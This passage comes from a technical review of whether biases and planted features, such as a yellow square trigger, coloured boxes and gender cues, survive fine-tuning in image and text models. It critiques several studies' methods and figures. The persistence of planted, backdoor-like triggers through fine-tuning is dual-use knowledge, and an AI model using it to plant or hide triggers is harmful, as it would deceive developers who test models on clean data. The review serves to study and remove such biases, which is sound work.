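The study's limits matter because few similar vision studies have followed it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes it as the exception in a literature mostly about language, although Wang and Russakovsky had also published on images by then.

The choice of architecture matters most. All the main results come from ResNet-18. In an appendix, Salman and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with several other standard architectures. They trained each one with and without the planted square, then fine-tuned both versions on clean CIFAR-10 images. With frozen layers, the square's effect transferred in these architectures too. With full-network fine-tuning, they all seemed more robust to the square than ResNet-18. The evidence that this planted feature survives full-network fine-tuning on clean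 data therefore comes mainly from ResNet-18, the architecture that seemed least robust to it.

It is unclear why ResNet-18 differed. The other networks needed more memory, so Salman and colleagues cut the batch size for them from 1,024 images to 512, which doubles the number of updates for the same number of passes over the data. Unless they also reran ResNet-18 with the smaller batch, the extra updates could account for part of the difference. ResNet-18's small size may also matter, but the experiment did not vary size separately from other aspects of the design.

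The frozen layers were not completely fixed, either. In ResNet-18, batch normalisation rescales each internal signal x as

γ (x − μ) / σ + β,

where μ and σ are the signal's mean and standard deviation, which adapted to the new dataset, and γ and β are learned weights, which stayed frozen.

This could make a planted feature stronger without changing any weight. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a signal responds mainly to yellow squares, and a square raises it by 2. If σ was 0.5 during pretraining, the normalised signal rises by 4 (taking γ as 1). If the signal hardly varies on clean target images and σ falls to 0.1, the same square raises the normalised signal by 20. The feature could also become weaker, since σ would rise if the target images contained many other things that excite the same signal. A run that also froze μ and σ would show how much of the measured transfer depends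 on their changing.

Normalisation also affects how far the road-sign results apply to ResNet-18. Gu and colleagues' network had no batch normalisation in its convolutional layers. In a layer that re-estimates σ, multiplying a signal's input weights by 10 would also multiply σ by 10, and the two changes would cancel. The effect of a square in ResNet-18 therefore depends on how large the response to it is compared with the signal's ordinary variation.

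The study also says little about how much clean data it takes to weaken a planted feature. Its target datasets cover a wide range of sizes, but they differ in many other ways:

| Dataset | Subject | Training images | Classes | Images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford 102 Flowers | Flowers | 2,040 | 102 | 20 |
| Caltech-101 | Mixed objects | 3,030 | 101 | 30 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | Cats and dogs | 3,680 | 37 | 99 |
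| FGVC Aircraft | Aircraft | 6,667 | 100 | 67 |
| Stanford Cars | Cars | 8,144 | 196 | 42 |
| Caltech-256 | Mixed objects | 15,420 | 257 | 60 |
| SUN397 | Scenes | 19,850 | 397 | 50 |
| Birdsnap | Birds | 32,677 | 500 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixed objects | 50,000 | 10 | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixed objects | 50,000 | 100 | 500 |
| Food-101 | Food | 75,750 | 101 | 750 |

Birdsnap has sixteen times as many images as Flowers but only about three times as many per class. The datasets' subjects also differ, and some are likely to contain more yellow patches than others. A yellow petal may activate some of the same features as the yellow square, giving fine-tuning a chance to change how the network uses them.

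Larger datasets also mean more training steps. With batches of 1,024, one pass takes 2 steps on Flowers and 74 on Food-101. If the square had less effect in the food model, the cause could be the number of different pictures, the number of updates or what the pictures show. To isolate the effect of dataset size, Salman and colleagues would have had to fine-tune on different-sized subsets of one dataset for the same number of steps.

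## Planting natural features by choosing which images to include

Results for a yellow square could overstate or understate how well the biases that worry developers survive fine-tuning. The square looks the same in every picture and little else in the data resembles it, so fine-tuning might remove the features that detect it without harming the network's other abilities. People in photographs of dogs vary in pose and clothing, and the features that respond to them may overlap with features the network needs.

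Salman and colleagues addressed this objection in their 2022 paper by choosing which pictures to include instead of altering them. Experimenters can take a collection that shows dogs with and without people and select a pretraining set in which people usually appear with dogs. The pictures are all real and correctly labeled, but the proportion that show people with dogs is artificial.

Selecting images gives experimenters less control than editing them. They can paste a square on any test image, but they cannot easily add a person to a photograph of a cat, so they have to compare different photographs. Choosing pictures with people also brings in things that tend to appear with them, such as sofas, pavements and leashes, and the model may rely on the people or on any of these other things.

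### Dogs with people

In their first experiment, Salman and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 to tell cats from dogs using pictures from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. In the pretraining pictures, dogs appeared with people but cats did not. They then fine-tuned the model on 485 cat pictures and 485 dog pictures without people, and tested it on other COCO pictures. The fine-tuned model was still sensitive to people, so a natural feature can survive fine-tuning on clean data too.

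Both stages use the same two labels, which makes the errors easier to interpret than those caused by the square. If the model has inherited the link between people and dogs, a person in the picture should make it more likely to predict "dog". If people just make the images harder to classify, the model should mistake each class for the other.

The composition of the source datasets is less clear. The paper's appendix gives these numbers of images:

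| Source dataset | Cats with people | Cats without people | Dogs with people | Dogs without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the correlation | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| With the correlation | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |

The second row contradicts the main text, where dogs always appear with people and cats never do. Its numbers are identical to those in the row for the paper's experiment on faces, so it is probably a copying error. If the table were right, a person in the image would indicate "dog" only 80% of the time instead of always, and the correlation coefficient would be 0.6 instead of 1. The experiments with the square never varied predictiveness, so evidence that a feature with 80% predictiveness survived would be useful, but this table is too doubtful to provide it.

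The first row also looks odd, and its 100 dogs may be a misprint for 1,000. If the number is right, the comparison model was trained on about a ninth as many pictures as the model with the planted feature, and on very few dogs, which could explain any difference between the two models.

Even with 1,000 dogs, the comparison model would be an imperfect clean twin, because its pretraining and fine-tuning data contain no people. People first appear in the test, and their novelty alone could affect the model's answers. A better twin would be trained on data in which people appear equally often with cats and with dogs.

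### Age and gender in faces

The second experiment has a twin of this better kind. Salman and colleagues trained networks to label faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, as young or old. Both source datasets had 10,000 faces, half of them young:

| Source dataset | Young men | Young women | Old men | Old women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
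| Planted | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |

In the planted set, 80% of the images showed young women or old men, so age could usually be guessed from gender. The model trained on this set struggled with young men and old women.

The researchers then fine-tuned both models on three sets of 10,000 new faces. One contained only women, one had four women for every man, and one had equal numbers of men and women. In each set, half the people of each gender were young and half were old, so gender did not help predict age.

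To measure the remaining bias, they compared accuracy on men with accuracy on women. This comparison has to be made within each age group. If a model correctly labels 90% of young women and old men but only 80% of young men and old women, its overall accuracy is 85% for each gender, which hides the bias.

After fine-tuning on each of the three sets, the planted model remained more sensitive to gender than its twin, both with frozen layers and with full-network fine-tuning. These six comparisons are not independent, because they all start from models trained on the same two source datasets. An unusual pair of source models could affect all six.

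One of the paper's charts shows results for a target set with equal numbers of men and women according to the main text, but for the set with 80% women according to the appendix, which adds that the main text omits the 50/50 results for lack of space. The appendix is more specific and is probably right. The conclusion doesn't depend on which version is right, since the appendix also charts all three sets under both kinds of fine-tuning.

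### Why a women-only set leaves the habit in place

A women-only set serves as the clean data here. Unlike the yellow square, whose input is zero in every clean picture, gender is still present in every face but never varies. The linear classifier can show the effect of such a constant feature.

Suppose a positive score means "old", and gender is +1 for men and −1 for women. The classifier also has a constant term, which it adds to every score. After pretraining, the gender weight is 0.5 and the constant is 0, so gender moves men's scores up by 0.5 and women's down by 0.5. Fine-tuning on equal numbers of young and old women then corrects the women's scores. Each step changes the gender weight and the constant by equal and opposite amounts, because their inputs are always −1 and +1. With squared loss, the result is:

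| | Gender weight | Constant | Shift for women | Shift for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | +0.5 |

The classifier now labels women without bias, but it is as biased towards labeling men "old" as it was before, and more photographs of women would not change that. Similarly, in the experiment, the model fine-tuned only on women was still more likely to label men old.

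Adding men corrects the shift in this example, at a speed that depends on their share of the data. A set that is one-fifth men corrects it 40% as fast as a set that is half men, but either would remove the shift entirely with enough training.

### Why balanced faces did not remove it

In the real networks, some of the bias survived even full-network fine-tuning on equal numbers of men and women. The yellow square's effect, by contrast, disappeared when Salman and colleagues fine-tuned every layer on balanced data.

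One possible reason is that a network cannot separate gender from age as easily as a square from a dog, because hair, skin and make-up carry information about both gender and age. Label noise could also contribute, because people often disagree about whether a face looks young. Fine-tuning that stops before it fits this noise can leave some of the reliance inherited from pretraining, as in the analysis by Declèves and colleagues.

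Fine-tuning may also have been too short to remove the bias. The settings listed for the face experiments are 20 passes through the data in batches of 1,024, or about 200 steps. They also include a weight decay of 0.01, 200 times the value in the experiment with cats and dogs. If the learning rate rose and fell linearly and momentum made each step ten times as effective, decay alone would have shrunk an unused weight by roughly 40%. The bias therefore survived fairly strong decay, although batch normalisation can cancel much of the shrinkage in the earlier layers. A longer run on the same faces would show whether the remaining bias was still fading.

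These results weaken the case for balanced data as a general remedy, although Wang and Russakovsky had more success by changing the fine-tuning data, often with little loss of accuracy.

### Biases that nobody planted

Because choosing images still plants a correlation on purpose, Salman and colleagues also tested biases already present in ordinary ImageNet models. They looked for features that are associated with one ImageNet class and easy to draw over a picture. A chain-like pattern shifted the source model's predictions towards "chainlink fence", a yellow circle towards "tennis ball", and a hat towards "cowboy hat".

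They then fine-tuned ImageNet models on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include no fences, balls or hats, and added the same features to its test images. With the chain pattern or the yellow circle added, the fine-tuned models predicted one class far too often, whether layers were frozen or the whole network was fine-tuned. Models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 spread their predictions almost evenly across the classes. The hat produced a similar difference between fine-tuned models and those trained from scratch. The researchers also found skewed predictions on several other target datasets, including Birdsnap and SUN397, where both the chain pattern and the circle had this effect.

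Tennis balls are round and yellow, so an ImageNet model should use that shape and colour to recognise them. The yellow circle became a spurious feature only when the task changed to one without tennis balls. Removing misleading correlations from the pretraining data would not prevent this kind of transfer, because this correlation was accurate in pretraining.

CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of test images in each class, so a perfect classifier would spread its answers evenly across the classes. A model that mistook as many cats for dogs as dogs for cats would have the same even spread. The scratch models could therefore have lost accuracy under the overlays without this measure showing it.

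### What a model trained from scratch can show

The models trained from scratch show that pretraining contributes to the skew, but not which part of pretraining is responsible. A model pretrained on ImageNet differs from one trained only on CIFAR-10 in many ways besides having been trained on images of tennis balls. For instance, it may respond more strongly to any bold shape drawn over a picture.

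A study of brain scans illustrates the problem. In 2024, Salmani and Lewis, in *Transfer Learning Can Introduce Bias*, compared two versions of the same network that detected Alzheimer's disease. They pretrained one on ImageNet and retrained its last three layers on the scans, and they trained the other from scratch. Over ten runs, overall accuracy was nearly the same, but the differences between groups of patients were not:

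| | Pretrained on ImageNet | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 92.3% | 91.7% |
| Gap between best and worst age group (points) | 5.25 | 0.99 |
| Gap between men and women (points) | 0.95 | 0.34 |

Learning to classify ImageNet's photographs of everyday objects wouldn't teach a network to link a patient's age with Alzheimer's disease, so the pretrained network's larger age gap is hard to explain as an inherited link between the two. The pretrained features may suit some patients' scans better than others. Freezing could also explain the gap, because the pretrained network could change only its last layers, while the network trained from scratch could change all of them. In either case, a pretrained model can look more biased than one trained from scratch without having inherited that bias.

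Two further controls would make the overlay tests more convincing. One is to draw an equally bold pattern that does not resemble any ImageNet class. If it skews the answers as much as the yellow circle does, the tennis-ball images are probably not the cause. The other is to pretrain again on ImageNet without the tennis-ball class and see whether the yellow circle loses its effect.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, applied the second kind of control to ordinary mistakes. They pretrained 7,540 models, each on a random half of the ImageNet classes, and adapted them to CIFAR-10 with frozen layers. For each class and each test picture, they compared the average probability of the correct label between models pretrained with the class and models pretrained without it. The difference measures how much the class helps or harms the prediction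 for that picture.

Jain and colleagues found that the ImageNet class "sorrel horse" strongly affected predictions for a CIFAR-10 image of a dog, which the transferred model often mistook for a horse. When they pretrained without that class, the model recognised the dog more often. They also found that the class "rapeseed" mostly affected predictions for yellow-green images, although CIFAR-10 has no rapeseed class. This makes it more plausible that images of tennis balls could teach a network to respond to yellow circles in an unrelated task.

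Removing a class doesn't always help. Jain and colleagues tested 26 of the 30 class-picture pairs with the strongest harmful influence, comparing 20 runs with the class and 20 without it. Without the class, the model got 16 of the pictures right more often, 9 less often and 1 equally often. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time. In a larger set of 112 pictures, 53% improved and 34% got worse. The model also learns useful features from a class that misleads it on one picture, and removing the class removes those too.

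### Corner text on chest X-rays

In a recent medical study, *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026), a natural bias seems to have survived full-network fine-tuning almost unchanged. Hospitals often stamp codes and other text in the corners of X-rays, and a model may learn to rely on this text instead of the lungs. The study examined a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into small patches and uses components called attention heads to select which patches to draw information from. One head, in the eighth of twelve layers, focused unusually strongly on single patches.

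They counted an X-ray as affected if this head gave the top-left corner more than twice as much attention as the middle. Before fine-tuning, 123 of 200 X-rays met this test. After full-network fine-tuning, 121 of those 123 still met it, and four others newly did. The average ratio of corner to lung attention fell only from 35.6 to 29.2.

The X-rays used for fine-tuning still had text in their corners, so this is not evidence about fine-tuning on clean data. Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that the text continued to help predict disease, because hospitals differ in both their labels and their patients. If so, fine-tuning rewarded the model for using the text. In the pet app example, the equivalent would be fine-tuning on photographs in which the dogs still wear leashes.

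The fine-tuning was also slight, with only 200 images and a low learning rate that was even lower in the earlier layers, so the head's weights may hardly have changed. In a second test, the researchers trained only the last two layers and the classifier, and 122 of the 123 cases remained. That result is not evidence about persistence, because the head comes before the layers that changed and its attention should have stayed exactly the same. The one lost case must have some other cause.

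The model was pretrained on ImageNet photographs, so it had not learned to diagnose disease from corner text either. The head seems to respond to sharp local contrast, which printed text has. Pretraining made the model tend to attend to high-contrast patches, but only training on X-rays could link them to a diagnosis.

It is also unclear whether the head affects diagnoses. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched it off in a separate X-ray classifier, 4.9% of predictions changed on affected images and 5.2% on the others. Switching off two more heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively. They conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, but the results fit equally well with a classifier that makes little use of the text.

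As a better test, they propose fine-tuning one copy of the model on X-rays with consistent text annotations and another on the same number of X-rays with the annotations removed. They would then add and remove the text in test images and count how many diagnoses change, instead of measuring attention, to see whether the model still relies on the text after fine-tuning on clean data.

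## Coloured boxes in CIFAR images

A good test of the X-ray model would need a feature that experimenters can add, remove or change without altering the rest of the image. Lubana and colleagues built image sets with such features for *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023). Unlike the attack success rate, their tests show whether a fine-tuned network gives the answer that the planted feature indicated in pretraining.

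The simplest set adds a box of 3 by 3 pixels to CIFAR-10 pictures, which measure 32 by 32 pixels. The box covers less than 1% of the picture, but its position alone identifies the label because each of the ten classes has its own position. In CIFAR-100, which has a hundred numbered classes, the colour of the box represents the first digit of the class number and its position represents the second. A third set, Dominoes, joins each CIFAR-10 picture to a small picture of clothing, and each kind of clothing always appears with the same class.

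Lubana and colleagues added a coloured box to 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the pretraining images in every class. The box always matches the image's class, so the experiment varies prevalence and keeps predictiveness at 100%. They pretrained a ResNet-18 on 47,500 images and then fine-tuned all of its layers on 2,500 others without boxes. Both stages use the same classes, so ordinary fine-tuning can keep the source model's last layer, whereas Salman and colleagues had to replace theirs.

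### What the four tests reveal

The table shows the results for networks pretrained on CIFAR-10 with boxes on 60% of the images. Fine-tuning used a medium learning rate of 0.01, a tenth of the usual starting rate for training from scratch. The scores are averages over three seeds.

| Test | Picture | Box | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | Labelled class | None | 75.7% |
| Cue | Labelled class | Position for that class | 98.4% |
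| Shuffled cue | Labelled class | Random position | 23.6% |
| Replaced image | Another class | Position for the labelled class | 83.4% |

The no-cue test measures how well the network recognises the pictures themselves. The jump of almost 23 points when the right box is added shows that the network uses the boxes.

In the other two tests, the box and the picture can indicate different classes. When the box is in a random position, a network that used only the picture would still score about 76%, while one that used only the box would score 10%, because a random position matches the picture's class one time in ten. The replaced-image test counts the box's class as correct, so a network that ignored the box would score about 10% and one that always followed it would score 100%.

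These two scores are consistent. If the shuffled box is equally likely to land in any of the ten positions, a score of 23.6% means the network follows the picture in only about 15% of the cases where the picture and the box disagree. The replaced-image score implies that it follows the box in a little over 80% of those cases.

A developer would normally run only the no-cue test. Its pictures contain no boxes, so it cannot reveal the model's reliance on them. The score even looks good next to the 47.5% reached by a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the same 2,500 pictures.

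That network also serves as a control. It scores 47.4% with the right box and 47.5% with a shuffled one, so shuffling the box does not lower the accuracy of a network that never learned to use it. The clothing cue in Dominoes is much larger, and adding it lowers the accuracy of a network trained from scratch, from 48.5% to 31%. The fine-tuned Dominoes network falls from 77.4% without clothing to 43.8% with shuffled clothing, and perhaps half of that drop is unrelated to pretraining.

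### Learning rate and prevalence

Lubana and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning at a small learning rate of 0.001. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Pretraining pictures with a box | Medium rate: no cue | Medium: shuffled cue | Medium: replaced image | Small rate: no cue | Small: shuffled cue | Small: replaced image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75.7 | 23.6 | 83.4 | 75.8 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
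| 70% | 75.8 | 27.7 | 78.6 | 74.9 | 16.3 | 91.1 |
| 80% | 71.3 | 37.6 | 63.6 | 69.9 | 15.7 | 90.9 |
| 90% | 67.2 | 49.6 | 46.6 | 64.7 | 15.3 | 90.7 |

At the small rate, the network follows the box about 90% of the time, regardless of prevalence. At the medium rate, it relies on the box less as prevalence rises, and when 90% of the pretraining pictures are marked, it follows the picture about as often as the box. At that prevalence, the two rates differ by only 2.5 points on the no-cue test but by 44 points on the replaced-image test.

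A more common cue is easier to unlearn, probably because prevalence also affects how much the network learns about the pictures. At 60% prevalence, the network can classify 19,000 pretraining pictures only by what they show, because they have no box. At 90%, there are only 4,750 such pictures, so the network starts fine-tuning with weaker picture features. It then makes more mistakes, which causes fine-tuning to change it more. At a medium rate, those changes may be large enough to disturb the features that detect the box.

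The other two datasets do not show the same trend. On Dominoes at the medium rate, the replaced-image score stays between 56% and 61%. On CIFAR-100 it rises from 85.3% to 90.5% as prevalence goes from 60% to 80%, then drops to 57.9% at 90%. At the small rate the drop is sharper, from 97.0% to 30.9%. Accuracy with the right box also falls, from 99.6% to 39.4%, so these networks either lost the ability to classify reliably by the boxes or never fully learned it. One or two unusual runs out of three could produce such a drop. Salman and colleagues also found no clear trend with prevalence for the yellow square, so there is no general rule yet.

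Lubana and colleagues also pretrained networks on data in which every picture had its box. Fine-tuning these networks on clean pictures removed their reliance on the boxes, even at a small learning rate. Their explanation is that the box alone was enough during pretraining, so the networks became entirely insensitive to the rest of the picture. Because none of the learned features helped with pictures that had no box, fine-tuning had to build new ones.

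How completely a network ignores the real feature probably depends on how hard that feature is to learn. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* used two-part images in which the easy half, a handwritten 0 or 1, predicted the label perfectly. The networks still encoded the other half well when it showed digits or clothing, but not when it showed CIFAR cars and trucks. The explanation is therefore plausible for boxes on CIFAR pictures, but a perfectly predictive cue might survive in a task with simpler pictures.

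A large learning rate can also stop a model from relying on the box, but Lubana and colleagues left the large-rate results out of their comparison because accuracy on clean pictures was often poor. They argue that fine-tuning at that rate is essentially training from scratch, and that 2,500 pictures are too few for that.

In separate runs, the researchers fine-tuned on more clean data, making 100 passes over the original CIFAR images, apparently the whole training set of 50,000. Networks fine-tuned at small and medium learning rates still responded to the boxes much as their source models did, while those fine-tuned at a large rate no longer responded to them. Too few training steps are therefore unlikely to explain why the response persisted at the small rate.

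Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, also found that large learning rates reduce reliance on spurious features, in both artificial and natural image sets. They trained their networks on biased data with some counterexamples, such as pictures whose spurious feature pointed to the wrong class, and they attribute much of the benefit to the networks' confident mistakes on these counterexamples. Clean data contain none, so a large rate must remove reliance on the box in some other way, probably by overwriting features that the box shares with the pictures.

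### Linear mode connectivity

Lubana and colleagues relate these results to the geometry of a network's weights. Let θ₁ be the weights before fine-tuning and θ₂ the weights after it. The blends

(1 − t) θ₁ + t θ₂, with t from 0 to 1,

lie on the straight line between them, and each blend is a working network with its own loss. The two networks are linearly mode connected if the loss of the blend never rises above (1 − t) L(θ₁) + t L(θ₂), where L is the loss on some dataset. A hump above that level is called a barrier. In practice researchers accept a barrier close to zero, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts it.

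A barrier can appear just because two networks store the same neurons in different orders. For example, a network that outputs max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x) computes |x| with weights (1, −1) or (−1, 1), but it outputs 0 for every input with the weights halfway between them, (0, 0). Lubana and colleagues therefore reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before they look for barriers.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) had found in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* that networks trained from pretrained weights stay in the same basin, a region of low loss without barriers. Lubana and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the boxes. At small and medium learning rates, they found no barrier between the source model and the fine-tuned one on pictures with boxes, and both networks responded similarly to the counterfactual tests. A large learning rate, or a box on every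 pretraining picture, produced a barrier and different responses. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore preserve the network's reliance on the boxes because it finds weights that fit the clean pictures without leaving the region where the network uses boxes.

Only part of this account is proved. Lubana and colleagues prove that, in a large enough network, some continuous path of low loss, not necessarily straight, joins any two solutions, even if they rely on different features. They found simple curved low-loss paths, but no straight ones, between networks trained with and without boxes.

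They conjecture that if a barrier remains after the neurons are matched, the two networks must rely on different features. They say they prove this for a network with one hidden layer and simplified data, but their theorem shows the converse, that two networks relying on features of different complexity cannot be linearly connected.

Neither the conjecture nor the theorem shows that two networks without a barrier between them always rely on the same features. For example, squared loss and logistic loss are convex in a linear classifier's weights, so no barrier can exist between two linear classifiers, even if one has a trigger weight of 2 and the other a trigger weight of 0. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions but consider them mainly theoretical. A developer still has to test a network on images with the cue to find out whether the network uses it.

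Work on text models gives the conjecture some support. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* that fine-tuned text classifiers formed clusters, with large barriers between clusters but none within them. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, models in one cluster largely ignored word order, while models in another used shortcuts based on syntax. The study compared the fine-tuned models with one another, not with their source model, so it does not show which behaviours came from pretraining.

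### Three attempts to remove the box habit

Lubana and colleagues also tested two existing methods and one of their own. Last-layer retraining is fixed-feature transfer applied to the original task. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning starts the same way, then trains every layer. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 after pretraining on data in which 60% of the pictures were marked.

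| Method | No cue | Cue | Shuffled cue | Replaced image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 70.6 | 88.1 | 21.0 | 70.7 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |
| Training from scratch on the clean pictures | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 9.69 |

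In last-layer retraining, the new layer starts from random weights and sees no boxes in training, yet it predicts the box's class for 57.1% of pictures that show something else. It can only have learned this link through frozen features that respond, for example, both to ships and to the box that stood for ships. These networks therefore pass on the association itself as well as a general sensitivity to boxes, which helps answer a question that the yellow square experiment left open.

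This was a harder test than the one the method was designed for. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* describes retraining the last layer on a small balanced set. In its best-known example, telling waterbirds from landbirds, that set shows both kinds of bird equally often on land and on water. Clean CIFAR images never contradict the cue in this way, so the box experiment gives little evidence of how well the method works with balanced data.

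Kumar and colleagues recommended training only the last layer (linear probing) before fine-tuning the whole network, to protect pretrained features. This made the later changes to those features 10 to 100 times smaller. On data that differed from the fine-tuning set, it raised accuracy by about 10 points over ordinary fine-tuning. The method helps when the pretrained features are good, as Kumar and colleagues assume, but it can also protect the features that detect a planted box.

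The method that Lubana and colleagues propose, connectivity-based fine-tuning, deliberately moves the network away from its pretrained solution. It adds three losses:

- The first is the ordinary classification loss on clean pictures.
- The barrier loss is |1 − L|, where L is the loss on pictures with boxes for a random blend of the current and pretrained weights, usually near the halfway point. Minimising it pushes L towards 1 and so creates a barrier. Without a target value, L could grow without limit.
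- The invariance loss compares the network's internal features for pictures with and without boxes. For each class, it takes the average features of each group and penalises the squared distance between the two averages.

On CIFAR-10 this almost eliminated reliance on the boxes, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. It worked less well on CIFAR-100. After pretraining with 90% marked images, the network still gave the box's class for 46.0% of replaced images, compared with about 1% by chance.

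The importance of the two added losses varies by dataset. With 70% marked pictures, removing the barrier loss raised the replaced-image score on CIFAR-10 from 8.6% to 18.6%, far below the 78.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100 it raised the score from 21.2% to 88.9%, almost as high as with ordinary fine-tuning. Without the invariance loss, some networks learned to avoid the answer that the cue suggested. On Dominoes with 80% prevalence, accuracy was 71.3% without the clothing but 20.1% with the right clothing.

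Connectivity-based fine-tuning needs labelled pictures that contain the cue, while the other methods in the comparison used only clean pictures and so had less information. A fairer comparison would have included ordinary fine-tuning on balanced data, which removed the yellow square's effect. The method may still be useful when a developer has examples with the cue but cannot move it or add it to other classes.

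### Does fine-tuning only add a wrapper?

A network that passes all four tests may still contain a mechanism for using the box. Several of the same researchers studied this possibility in language models in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). They pretrained small models on artificial strings of letters. In one setting, the counting examples almost always required counting a's. They then fine-tuned the models to count b's, sometimes on strings that always had one more b than a. On those strings, a model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

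After fine-tuning at a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the model's ability to count a's, while performance on b's fell. Jain, Kirk and colleagues call the small, local change made by fine-tuning a "wrapper", because it changes how the model uses an old capability without deleting it. A linear classifier could still predict the number of a's from the model's activations. A higher learning rate sometimes damaged the old capability more, which is consistent with the box results.

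They also tested models that write short children's stories. They pretrained models on stories that included plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, and then trained them to write twists again. After 30 steps of this last stage, between 44% and 88% of the models' stories had a twist, depending on the fine-tuning method, compared with 31% for a control model pretrained without twists. By 3,000 steps the control had largely caught up.

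A wrapper is not in itself bias transfer, because the fine-tuned model may no longer respond to the planted feature. But with a wrapper, that response could return quickly if someone fine-tuned the model again.

Later studies disagree about how superficial the changes from fine-tuning usually are. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argue that earlier work often chose tasks that the pretrained model could already do. They fine-tuned language models on arithmetic and other mathematical tasks that the models initially did badly. The models' components stayed mostly the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did, which suggests more rewiring than a thin wrapper would need. They did not test whether older capabilities survived, so a model could build new connections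 and still keep its older capabilities.

*Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) compares thirteen pairs of models and reports evidence that fine-tuned language models can still use their predecessors' internal signals and return to their predecessors' behavior.

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) is the study closest to the box experiments. It examines Laya, a 421-million-parameter text model that chooses between options, each with a name and a description. The description should decide the answer, but the model often relies on the name. Khan and colleagues measured this by attaching the names to the wrong descriptions in 951 artificial questions. The shortcut was already in the released model, and they did not plant it.

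| Model | Questions on which it followed the name |
|---|---|
| Released model | 52.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.8% |
| Extra examples with neutral names | 51.6% |
| Extra examples with names on the wrong descriptions | 6.8% |
| Extra examples of both kinds | 10.9% |

Neutral names, such as letters or numbers, neither support nor contradict the shortcut, much like clean data. Names placed on the wrong descriptions contradict it, as balanced data do, and only these mismatched names removed most of the shortcut. The comparison is not exact, because the original examples stayed in the training set and still rewarded reliance on names.

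Khan and colleagues then blocked the paths through which the model reads the descriptions when it scores the options. Models that had learned from both kinds of extra example went back to following the name on 56% to 58% of a smaller set of questions. They conclude that the old pathway persists but the descriptions outweigh it. However, a model that cannot read the descriptions has little except the names to use, and the names were right in most of its fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning could therefore have preserved or strengthened the pathway. Repeating the fine-tuning and blocking with a model that had never learned the shortcut would help separate these explanations.

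## How many fine-tuning images it takes to remove a gender cue

In the box experiments, the learning rate mattered more than whether fine-tuning used 2,500 clean pictures or the whole training set. In 2023, Wang and Russakovsky examined the amount of data more closely by fine-tuning face classifiers on eleven sample sizes, from 16 photographs to about 130,000. Their planted feature was gender, which, unlike the boxes, also appeared in the fine-tuning data. There it was often linked to the label, so fine-tuning could either weaken or reinforce a classifier's reliance on it.

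### Planting gender through the pretraining task

Because experimenters can't paste a gender onto a photograph as they can a yellow square, Wang and Russakovsky made gender the pretraining label. They trained a ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, from scratch to sort CelebA faces into men and women. This forces the network to learn features that detect gender, and Wang and Russakovsky treat it as an extreme case of a model with gendered features. The control networks learned to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces.

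Gender is the correct label during this pretraining and becomes a spurious feature only when the task changes, like the yellow circle that ImageNet models associate with tennis balls. The source model also hasn't learned to link gender with bags under the eyes or any other attribute in the new tasks. The experiment therefore tests whether a network that already has gender features is more likely to use them when the fine-tuning data link gender to the label.

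Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned every layer on eleven attributes, one at a time. To choose them, they drew on *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky, 2020), which had set aside attributes that were very rare, inconsistently labelled or labelled differently for men and women. "Young" was in the last group because men labelled young looked much older than women labelled young.

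Wang and Russakovsky measured bias as the difference between the false positive rates for women and men. For eyebags (CelebA's name for bags under the eyes), the false positive rate is the share of people without them whom the model labels as having them. Suppose a model mislabels 50 of 1,000 women without eyebags and 200 of 1,000 men without them. The rates are 5% and 20%, and the gender gap, women minus men, is −0.15. A lower threshold for a positive answer produces more false positives for both groups. Wang and Russakovsky set the threshold so that each model predicted the attribute as often as it occurred.

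If most people with eyebags in the fine-tuning data are men, a network can learn to use gender from those data alone. The evidence of transfer is therefore the difference between the gender-pretrained model's gap and the controls' gaps.

### Four attributes out of eleven

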